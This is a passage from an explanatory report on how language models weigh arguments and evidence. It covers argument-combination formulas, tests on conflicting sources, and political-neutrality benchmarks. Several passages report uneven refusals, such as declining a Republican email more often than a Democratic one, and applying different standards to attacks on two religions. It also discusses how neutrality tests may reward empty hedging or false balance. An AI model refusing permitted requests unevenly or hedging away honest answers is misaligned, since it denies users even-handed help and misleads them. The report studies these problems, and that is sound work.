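
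None of the models moved towards false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 used wording that asserted the scientific consensus nearly three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen 2.5 asserted it somewhat more often, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Users' concern had almost no effect on any of the models, so they were responding to doubt in particular. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the one to the sceptic more assertive in 64% of cases, which suggests that the change was real but often subtle.

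Llama wasn't equally firm on every subject. When users doubted vaccines, its rebuttals of common myths contained slightly less consensus language than before. After five turns of increasing scepticism about climate change, Llama asserted basic facts less firmly and rejected myths more firmly. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Cheon warns that this part of the study used few questions.

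Mistral's steadiness may not be a strength either. Cheon trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's position may therefore have stayed steady mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. After five turns of pressure, it too became more assertive. These are small models, and larger ones may respond differently.

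The evidence about climate change is the same whoever asks, so tripling the consensus language isn't weight-of-evidence reporting. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a person who doubts the science may need to hear about the agreement more than someone who accepts it. But a user who suspects that climate scientists copy one another will learn little from being told more firmly that they agree. The measurements that persuaded the scientists would at least address that suspicion, and Cheon's word counts don't show whether Llama's answers included any.

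## How well models weigh arguments and evidence

A model that can read the studies and objections behind a dispute could try to assess the arguments themselves instead of reporting how many experts take each side. For the invented city's congestion charge, a careful assessment would take five steps:

1. List the distinct arguments, merging those that differ only in wording. The 600 copies of the campaign letter contribute only the arguments that one copy contains.
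2. Separate factual premises from value premises. "The charge will speed up buses, and that matters more than cheap driving" contains one of each.
3. Check the evidence for each factual premise, for instance by looking up bus speeds before and after other cities introduced a charge.
4. Match objections to replies. If opponents argue that traffic will only move to streets outside the zone, someone may have counted cars there. If nobody has answered an objection, the assessment should record that.
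5. Combine the results into a judgement about the conclusion.

Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the end. If the list of arguments omits the objection that the only road to the hospital lies inside the zone, careful work on the other arguments won't recover it. The last step is the easiest to overlook because people usually do it in their heads, but how they do it can change the verdict.

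### A formula for combining arguments

Computational argumentation represents debates as networks of claims that attack or support one another. One of its standard formulas is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the full formula, and *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) applies it to AI summaries.

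Every argument starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1, which states how strong it looks before anyone responds to it. The formula first merges the strengths x₁ to x_k of all the arguments that attack a claim into one force:

F = 1 − (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − x_k)

With no attackers, F is 0. The same calculation gives the force of the supporters. If A is the force of the attack and S the force of the support, the claim's final strength is

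- τ, if A and S are equal
- τ × (1 − (A − S)), if the attack is stronger
- τ + (1 − τ) × (S − A), if the support is stronger.

Suppose the claim that the city should introduce the charge starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.7 and two attacks of strength 0.4 each. The attacks combine to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The support is stronger by 0.06, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53.

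A reply changes the strength of the attack it answers, which then changes the strength of the claim. If someone answers one of the two attacks with an argument of strength 0.5, that attack drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The combined strength of the attacks is then 0.52, and the claim's strength rises to 0.59.

### When weak arguments are many

Suppose that opponents add a third attack of strength 0.4 instead. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, which exceeds the support, and the claim falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.084) = 0.458. The verdict has moved from just above the starting point to below it, although no argument has become better or worse. The combination rule makes the result depend on the number of arguments, which assessing arguments was supposed to avoid.

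Other rules treat the number of arguments differently. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) compares DF-QuAD with the quadratic energy model, which adds up the supporting strengths and subtracts the attacking ones to get E. The claim then moves a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way from its base score towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative. *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics* (2026) contrasts product rules, under which attacks accumulate, with a rule that counts only the strongest attack. The table applies all three approaches to the example, using the largest single strength in place of F for the last one.

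| Rule | Two attacks of 0.4 | Three attacks of 0.4 | Twelve attacks of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.53 | 0.458 | 0.491 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.495 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strongest attack only | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

When the claim faces two attacks, DF-QuAD raises its score and quadratic energy lowers it, although both rules start from identical scores. Under either rule, twelve very weak attacks outweigh a strong supporting argument, but they have little effect under a rule that counts only the strongest attack.

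How to combine weak arguments depends on why they are weak. Twelve small but real drawbacks of the charge should add up, so counting only the largest would be a mistake. Twelve versions of the same minor point should count once. Twelve claims that are each probably false are harder to combine. The product in DF-QuAD has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent claims is true, but one true minor objection may still be no reason to abandon the charge. A single strength score doesn't show whether an argument is unlikely to be right or is right but unimportant.

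Splitting an argument into several also gives it more weight under the rules that accumulate. One attack of 0.4 leaves the claim at 0.65 under DF-QuAD, but if a model lists that attack twice in different words, the claim drops to 0.53. Najera and colleagues found that models disagree widely about how many distinct arguments a set of comments contains, so this could happen unintentionally. A campaign could also do it deliberately by asking a chatbot for fifty objections.

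### Do models find the arguments?

A list of arguments can also be too short. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same 195 questions from Room for Debate, a New York Times series in which invited writers answered a question. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning that no other argument in an equal-sized sample from the same group substantially overlapped with them. For five models from different companies, the figure was 3.4%.

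When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote in favor of keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and dropping the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about advertisers who exploit social anxiety, standards that differ between cultures, and the religious meaning of purification.

The gap is partly due to how the arguments were collected. An editor who invites several writers presumably wants them to make different points. Each model, however, answered without seeing the others' answers, and the researchers kept one representative argument per model. When they asked for a varied set of essays, 45% to 82% of each model's main arguments were unique, but a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments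 that several writers shared and 67.8% of those that only one writer made.

A model working from memory is most likely to miss arguments like the hospital objection, which appears in one comment out of 1,000. A model that reads the comments is more likely to find it, because the argument is in its input. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap among supporting points, with 41.0% of people's points being unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a particular case or remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from cars, while models more often gave general principles.

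Models that score essays may make this worse. All six automatic evaluators in the study, including one that scored argument quality, tended to prefer essays with a common main argument to those with a unique one. This may not be an error, since the study measured variety and a common argument may well be better. But when a human essay and a model's essay made the same main argument, the argument-quality evaluator favoured the model's essay in 96.2% of debates. The choice of argument can't explain that preference, so it probably has much to do with how models develop and present a case.

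### Checking conflicting evidence

In early tests, models were easily swayed by how a page was presented. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two web passages supporting opposite answers, and measured how often the model's answer followed each passage. Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question made a passage substantially more likely to sway the model, although the line added no evidence. Scientific references had little effect or a negative one.

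Some of this is defensible, because a relevant passage is usually more useful than a vague one, and a model that can't open a reference can't check whether it supports the text. More worryingly, the models' 1-to-5 ratings of how convincing a passage was had little connection with which passages swayed them. These models were of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

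In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a dataset, CONFACT, of 611 claims that fact-checkers had already rated and for which Google's top ten results included pages on both sides. Of these, 486 were false and 125 were true. One method had a model answer from each retrieved passage separately and took the majority verdict. It was right about 80% of the time, more often than any other basic method, but answering "false" to every claim would have been right about as often.

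Ge and colleagues therefore also calculated macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, so a method can't score well by doing badly on the rarer kind. On this measure, majority voting scored about 46 out of 100, while direct answers from Llama 3.1 and Mistral scored 66 and 71. The researchers describe the rarer kind as claims for which most of the retrieved evidence is misleading, so counting passages should be expected to fail on them.

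Giving the models expert background on each source's reliability raised those scores to 68 and 73. Removing unreliable sources beforehand made almost no difference. Ranking passages partly by credibility lowered the scores, probably because a reputable page may contain little about the claim. People also found the task hard. Four researchers who tried 20 of the claims between them were right only about half the time and often answered "unsure".

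Unlike CONFACT, where every question has one answer, the RAMDocs dataset from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with up to three. For instance, a question about Michael Jordan may have one answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. The number of documents supporting each correct answer varies, and other documents are false or irrelevant. A response counted as right only if it included every correct answer and no false one. The best system scored 34.4%. It gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate for up to three rounds, and had another copy summarise the result. The same model scored 32.6% when given all the documents at once.

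In a further test, Wang and colleagues kept one document supporting one correct answer and increased the number supporting another from one to three. The ordinary method's score fell by up to 8% because the model tended to drop the answer with less support, although the two answers were about different people and didn't conflict. In a policy dispute, a model could likewise drop a sound point made in one document when several others make a different point. Adding up to three false documents to questions with two correct answers lowered the ordinary method's score much more, by 46%.

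### Recognising the kind of disagreement

Sources can disagree because one is out of date, because one is wrong, or because the question is contested, and each case calls for a different answer. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label the disagreements in real search results for 458 queries, and specified a suitable response to each type. For conflicting opinions or research findings, this was a neutral summary of the different views. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided one only 36.2% of the time. Models typically gave a single view, or several views with a strong lean towards one. When Gemini first had to name the type of disagreement, it gave a suitable response 73.3% of the time.

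Some of the original failures may have been good answers. The category includes questions such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, but also whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. If most of the paracetamol trials agree, a neutral summary would be false balance, but an answer that favoured the better evidence would fail the test.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. It splits the answer into separate claims, compares each with every source, and computes two scores, both of which are better when lower. The first is the share of claims that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts. The second takes the sources that either support or contradict a claim, finds the share that contradict it, and averages that share over all claims.

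For example, if three studies predict that the charge will cut traffic and one doesn't, the claim "the charge will cut traffic" scores 1/4 on the second measure. The claim "three studies predict less traffic and one does not" scores 0, because a source counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it.

Liu and colleagues asked three models to write short reports on 100 contested topics. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted with at least one source. With detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims, the share fell only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3 32B. The scoring method may explain some of these results, because it splits a balanced passage such as "A reports a fall. B reports no change" into two claims, each of which contradicts a source.

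A low score is also desirable only when the sources deserve similar attention. The measure treats all sources alike, so a model could lower its score by hedging about a well-established fact whenever a conspiracy website appeared in its search results. The researchers acknowledge that the measure omits source reliability and suggest adding it.

The score was more useful as feedback to the models. When Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims conflicted with a source and asked them to answer again, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose for all four models, from 84.9% to 89.0% in the best case. The feedback occasionally made answers worse. One model correctly answered that importing and selling chewing gum is illegal in Singapore but chewing it is not, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated the opposite.

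### Matching objections to replies

To judge a debate, a model must work out which arguments respond to which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using debates that people had mapped to show which arguments attack or support which others. They gave four models only the text and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with those from QuAD, the formula that DF-QuAD was developed from, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

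For debates of about 13 arguments, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain request and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to map the relations first. Correlations were lower for longer debates. With the better prompt, the correlation on three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the one with 33 and 0.33 for the one with 39.

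Irrelevant features also affected the rankings. With the plain prompt, the models agreed with the formula much better on the shortest quarter of the arguments (a correlation of 0.42) than on the second-longest quarter (0.11). Agreement also varied with an argument's place in the debate, from 0.31 in the second quarter to slightly below zero in the third. The better prompt almost removed the effect of length, but agreement still varied with position, from 0.41 to 0.72. When the researchers reordered the debates without changing who answered whom, Llama 3 70B generally did worse, so it had relied partly on the order of the arguments.

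A low correlation doesn't prove that a model judged badly. The formula started every argument at 0.5, whatever its content. A silly argument that nobody answered would stay at 0.5, while a good one with a single unanswered objection of strength 0.5 would fall to 0.25. A reader who ranked the good argument higher would disagree with the formula and would probably be right. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, also date from 2024.

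### Formula, direct answer or vote?

A November 2026 comparison by Han, Xiong and Ma, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used newer models and real outcomes. They collected 2,186 yes-or-no questions about how debates ended, drawn from six sources. The questions cover outcomes such as whether a reply changed someone's mind online, which side won over more of an audience, whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court, and what happened to Wikipedia articles that editors had proposed to delete.

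| Method | All debates | Wikipedia deletion debates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers directly | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Most common of five answers from that model | 76.4% | 97.2% |
| Perplexity Decider answers directly | 77.0% | 97.8% |
| Count of speakers on each side | 71.8% | – |
| ArgLLM: arguments written by the model, combined by DF-QuAD | 64.6% | 83.6% |
| Qnt-Arg: arguments based on each speaker, combined by DF-QuAD | 78.4% | 97.8% |

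The study's "majority voting" (second row) is a vote among five answers from one model. Counting speakers, which is a headcount in the sense used here, did worse than asking the model directly. ArgLLM, which has the model write its own arguments for and against, did much worse still. A formula evidently can't make up for arguments that have little to do with the debate.

Qnt-Arg, the researchers' own method, writes an argument from the perspective of each actual speaker, and it did best overall. Much of its advantage came from its starting probability for the outcome, which it took from Perplexity Decider, a model that scores fixed answer options. When Qnt-Arg started from 0.5 instead, its accuracy fell to 74.7%, about the same as DeepSeek's direct answers. It beat Decider alone by 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 questions. Where Decider was already at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected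 25 errors and introduced 33. Adding a second layer of arguments that responded to the first gained only 0.09 points.

Most of these outcomes show who persuaded an audience or a judge, not who was right. A model that predicts an audience's reaction perfectly must also predict the audience's mistakes.

### Wikipedia's deletion debates

The deletion debates look like a better test, because Wikipedia has a rule that they are not votes. Editors discuss whether to keep an article, delete it, merge it into another or redirect readers elsewhere. An administrator or another experienced editor then closes the discussion, and should decide by the quality of the reasons, judged against the site's policies. Ten people who write that they like a band should count for less than one who shows that no independent publication has covered it.

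A model that scores 97% on such debates may be counting recommendations, which is a simpler explanation than skill at weighing reasons. Participants usually begin their comments with "keep" or "delete". Han and colleagues removed statements of the outcome and the voting results, but these recommendations would probably still show which side had more support. If the closing editor usually agrees with the majority, a model could predict the outcome well from the count alone.

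The results can't separate these explanations, because the study reports the count of speakers only for all six sources together. They also don't show how closely Wikipedia's decisions follow the majority. Decisions should often match the majority even if every closing editor obeys the rule, since experienced participants know the policies and tend to support the side that the policies favour. The questions were also easy because, for each of the 250 discussions, the model judged the true outcome and one wrong outcome picked at random, which might be a redirect that nobody had suggested. Testing whether models can weigh reasons would require discussions that an editor closed against the majority.

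### Should a model weigh the arguments at all?

Even a model that did well on all these tests might have biases that its ordinary answers don't reveal. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but they took sides much more often when they compared two opposing answers, even though the instructions allowed a tie. In moral dilemmas, for example, they often favoured the option that saved more lives.

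Preferring the better argument is a judge's job, so fewer ties don't prove bias. However, the share of ties depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models had written the arguments. The researchers conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance. The share of ties can't quite establish that, because a judge could switch sides without declaring more ties, but it does show that a neutral chatbot can't be assumed to be a neutral judge. (Whether models lean politically is a question for the next section.)

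A judge's bias is more serious when more people rely on that judge. A thousand newspaper editors who assess the case for a road toll will make different mistakes, and readers can compare them. If millions of people ask one model, they all receive the same mistake, and their later agreement is no more evidence than that of the guru's followers in Goldman's example. Asking several models helps less than one might expect, because the five models in Kim and colleagues' study made much the same arguments even though they came from different companies.

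A third objection is that evidence can't settle some of the weights. Measuring how many minutes a bus passenger saves and how much a driver pays doesn't establish that the time should be weighted at 0.7 and the money at 0.4. If a model supplies both weights, it makes a political choice for the reader.

Defenders of argument assessment can reply that a system should show its steps. A reader who thinks one of the three attacks on the congestion charge is worthless can set its score to zero and see the claim's strength return from 0.458 to 0.53. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) proves that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of a supporting argument never lowers the strength of the claim it supports, so such corrections have predictable effects. Showing the steps this way is better than explaining the result in prose, because a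 prose explanation may not match what swayed the model. The ratings in Wan and colleagues' study did not match what swayed the model either.

So far, making a model's reasoning fully open to inspection has reduced its accuracy. ArgLLM, whose verdict follows entirely from scores a reader can inspect, was ten percentage points less accurate than a direct answer from the same model. Qnt-Arg recovered the lost accuracy largely by starting from another model's unexplained score, which a reader can change but has no basis for judging. Showing the steps also helps only people who read them, and most chatbot users want a short answer.

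Another reply is to have the model judge only factual premises. It could report that traffic will probably fall, that the evidence on shop closures is thin, and that nobody has answered the objection about the hospital, and let readers decide who ought to pay. This answers much of the objection about values and limits the damage from a biased judge, because a reader or a journalist can check a factual verdict against the evidence. The model would still be unreliable about facts, as the tests on conflicting sources show.

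It also leaves the model to choose which premises to check. "Traffic will fall" and "cleaners on night shifts will pay more than office workers" are both factual premises. A summary that confirmed the first and omitted the second would favour the charge, even though it contained no value judgement or false statement. The model should therefore check the factual premises on both sides and name any it could not check.

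## What tests of political neutrality reward

Developers test their models for political neutrality and adjust them until the scores improve, so whatever a test rewards can end up in the answers people read. Nearly all of these tests reward equal treatment of opposing sides, and they differ mainly in what has to be equal. A test could instead reward a model for correctly reporting how many people hold each view, or for finding the better argument.

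American developers also have a commercial reason to do well on these tests. In July 2025 the White House issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that companies responded by tuning their models against various evaluations. They say the evaluations by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic look only for a liberal or conservative slant, involve no human raters, and never rigorously define terms such as "balance". If they are right, OpenAI's evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, rewards equal treatment of the American left and right and could miss unequal treatment on an issue that divides people in some other way.

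### Should a neutral model change anyone's mind?

In his 2025 essay, Stray rejects defining a neutral model as one that leaves people's political opinions unchanged. He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several models made people more likely to favour Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train a model until such shifts vanished, but that model would resist every change in people's opinions, including justified ones, and might hide facts or lie to prevent them.

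Some residents of the invented city would probably become more supportive of the congestion charge if they learned of the ten economists' traffic forecast. A model trained to have no effect on opinion would have to omit the forecast or add enough opposing material to cancel its effect. Stray thinks better facts and arguments ought to persuade people. He counts a shift in opinion as a sign of bias only if the model caused it unfairly, for instance by leaving out an important perspective.

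### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed asking the people who disagree. Under *maximum equal approval*, a neutral answer is the one that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. Stray and colleagues later put this into mathematical form. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Discard any answer if some other answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, P. The neutral answer is then

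y* = the answer y in P with the smallest f(s₁(y), s₂(y))

where f measures imbalance. The main analysis uses the difference between the two approval scores, |s₁ − s₂|. One alternative uses their ratio, and another picks the answer that does best with whichever side likes it less. If the frontier contains an answer with exactly equal approval, all three versions choose it.

Discarding the beaten answers matters because both sides can give a bad answer the same rating. A refusal that both sides rate at 0.3 is perfectly balanced, but it is discarded if both sides prefer another answer.

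The researchers tested the definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes, and named the resulting dataset PARETO. For each issue, they took ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, and lightly edited them into prompts. Five models, given minimal instructions, wrote their default answers to every prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs. Each participant stated a position on four issues, then read and rated one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it.

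The table shows average approval from the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, and how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
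| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Each score is an average rating of agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where "agree" counts as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore slightly below "agree" and does not mean that 68% of people approved.

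Four of the five default answers leaned liberal. Grok's average gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides liked its answers less. Grok also pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and the average hides these differences. On school vouchers and hate speech, most models' default answers did better with conservatives.

Only the balanced answer came from a prompt that asked for both sides, so the study can't show whether Claude or Gemini would have done better with the same instructions. About 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, or 93 from each side if they divided evenly. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the two sides' average ratings has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could determine which answer does best on a single issue. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

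### What people approve of

Replacing an answer that argued for a participant's own side with the balanced one lowered approval by less than 10% on average, so users might accept a balanced chatbot even when a partisan one is available. The same replacement lowered agreement that the answer was fair by at most 2%, though one might have expected it to raise agreement. Participants evidently found an answer that argued only for their side about as fair as one that included both. Stray and colleagues say their questions measure "ideologically-motivated approval".

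Some participants objected to any mention of the other side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for an answer on their own side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Very low ratings made up 4% of ratings for balanced answers and 7% for default answers, but critics of the balanced answers complained more often of false both-sides-ism. That complaint doesn't show that the balance is false on an issue like vouchers, which is partly a question of values.

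### Equal say for small sides

Maximum equal approval measures approval within each side, so the size of the sides makes no difference. Suppose 95% of a city's residents are on one side of a dispute and 5% are on the other. An answer that scores 0.80 with the majority and 0.40 with the minority averages 0.78 across the city. A second answer scores 0.60 with both. If these are the only candidates, the rule chooses the second, although its average approval is only 0.60.

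Stray and colleagues defend giving each side an equal say as a way to protect minorities. Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties alike preserves the existing order. The researchers reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, so an equal say helps them, and that opposing sides often disagree about who has the power. They also allow for a version in which approval depends on how many people take each side.

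Headcounts matter again when someone has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n, the rule guarantees representation to every like-minded group of at least n/k people. In a city of 200,000 adults, an answer with room for four positions would guarantee a place to any group of 50,000. People who want to charge only lorries might not reach that number, however good their case. The researchers say explicitly that the rule represents people, not ideas. It is a reasonable way to choose whose approval to measure, but it would not turn up the objection about hospital access that one commenter in the invented city raised.

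### Paired prompts

Anthropic's main test compares a model's answers to opposing requests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task. A pair of this kind might ask for an essay supporting a congestion charge and an essay opposing it. A Claude model then grades the answers on three properties:

- Even-handedness is whether the model engages with both prompts in comparable depth and quality.
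- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges other viewpoints.
- Refusals are cases where the model declines the request.

The even-handedness score rewards equal treatment. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), a model that defends one position at length but gives its opposite a single sentence would score poorly. The post connects this with the constitution, Anthropic's document setting out the values it wants Claude to have, and summarises the constitution's principle as treating political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It also states that answers should be accurate and let people reach their own conclusions, but the score measures equal treatment much more directly than accuracy.

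Comparing answers reveals faults that no single answer would. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a site run by AI, reports that GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten. Someone who saw only a refusal of the Republican request might have taken it for a general policy of caution.

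Anthropic's scores have risen almost to the maximum. In November 2025 it reported 94% for its newest model (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). In April 2026 it reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October, according to The Stochastic Parrot, it was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If that run used the same 1,350 pairs and the score is the share that passed, only about 13 pairs failed, so the test can register little further improvement.

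Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 with Claude's public system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes directions to be even-handed. The result therefore describes how the model behaves in Claude's own app. Other companies' products built on the same model may behave differently, though Anthropic encourages developers to include similar instructions. Anthropic has also changed its grading software, which slightly altered earlier models' results, so the earlier score of 94% and the later score of 99% may not be directly comparable.

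The reliability of the scores also depends on the grader. In notes published with the test, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. A similar exercise with human graders produced only 85% agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some disagreements between the model graders in which GPT-5 passed a pair of answers even though one of them, while neutral and apparently helpful, had not engaged with the request.

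The Stochastic Parrot also tried 36 pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Two judges from companies other than Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of the pairs for each model. That is encouraging, but with so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

Most users also don't ask for a pair of essays. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Users rarely asked whom to vote for. They more often asked questions such as where candidates stand on an issue, and those mainly need a correct answer. A model that described both candidates' positions incorrectly but in equal depth could still look even-handed.

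### Covering more views

OvertonBench is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that people in a society consider acceptable. As Stray and colleagues describe it, an answer's score is the proportion of perspectives within that window that it includes, and the benchmark's developers based the score on a study with 1,208 participants.

Suppose residents of the invented city hold four reasonable positions: introduce the charge, reject it, charge only lorries, or wait until the buses improve. An answer that includes three of them covers 75% of the positions. Adding the fourth raises coverage to 100%, whether half the city holds it or one resident in fifty does. The score therefore rewards breadth over headcounts and argument quality.

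This makes OvertonBench useful for finding views that a model habitually omits. It resembles equal coverage, one of the fairness measures for summaries, but it counts positions across the whole dispute instead of comparing how well the answer covers each side's arguments. Its weakness is that adding a perspective never lowers the score. Stray and colleagues point out that a longer answer may be harder to read, and that including one group's view can reduce another group's approval. The extra length may be worthwhile for someone who wants to know the options, but four positions without an assessment won't help much if the reader wants to know which forecast is more reliable.

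### Catching empty hedging

A model can also treat both sides equally by giving neither a useful answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a pair of scores designed to prevent this. The researchers give a model matching prompts about subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They ask the model to argue a positive and a negative position on each subject.

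*Sentiment consistency* measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. A judge model looks for 38 techniques in seven categories, including both false balance and false claims of consensus, and decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. *Helpfulness consistency* is the average of the judge's ratings of each answer as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. The name is less accurate because the judge rates the answers separately.

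A model that hedges everything scores well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness. A model that enthusiastically adopts whatever slant the prompt invites can do the opposite. To do well on both, a model has to engage with the request and keep its rhetoric consistent.

In their main example, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity and an attack on Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity, with sections on abuse, colonialism and patriarchy. For Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, offered criticism of particular laws and movements, and stressed the diversity of Muslims. Either answer might seem defensible alone, but the model applied a different standard to each religion.

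Phan and colleagues then used the scores' underlying ideas to train a small model, Qwen3-14B. For prompts about sentiment, the training reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

An evasive answer earns little reward, however balanced its tone, because its helpfulness is low. Adding the two parts instead would have given a perfectly balanced but empty answer the full reward for balance. The table compares the trained model's results with those of several larger models.

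| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model had an advantage because its training used the same list of techniques as the test and rewarded the qualities that the test measures. To reduce this problem, the researchers used different judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro in training and GPT-5.5 in the test, and they report that the model also improved on other benchmarks. The results show that a fairly small amount of training, with roughly 500 prompts for each score, can make answers both more consistent and less evasive, but they don't show that a 14-billion-parameter model understands politics better than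 GPT-5.5.

Scores also depend heavily on how a test defines equal treatment. No model's sentiment score exceeded 62% here, while Anthropic's models score above 90% on the company's own test. Writing two answers of comparable depth is easier than avoiding every difference in emphasis, scepticism and tone that a judge can find with a list of 38 techniques.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Suppose one user asks a model to argue that the congestion charge will reduce traffic, and another asks it to argue that the charge won't. If car counts from similar cities nearly all show a reduction, an honest model will give the first user strong evidence and tell the second that the evidence for their requested argument is weak. The two answers will differ in confidence and perhaps in length. A test that rewards symmetry may count these differences as bias, which gives developers a reason to train models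 towards false balance.

Anthropic's principle offers a partial reply, because equal rigour doesn't require equal conclusions. A model can examine both forecasts with the same care and find that only one is well supported. A good grader would pass that pair of answers. But a grader judging "comparable depth and quality" has to decide whether a weaker answer reflects weaker evidence or less effort, and it may be hard to tell without checking the evidence. Rewarding a model for acknowledging opposing perspectives carries a similar risk on factual questions, though the acknowledgement is harmless if the model adds that the perspective has little support.

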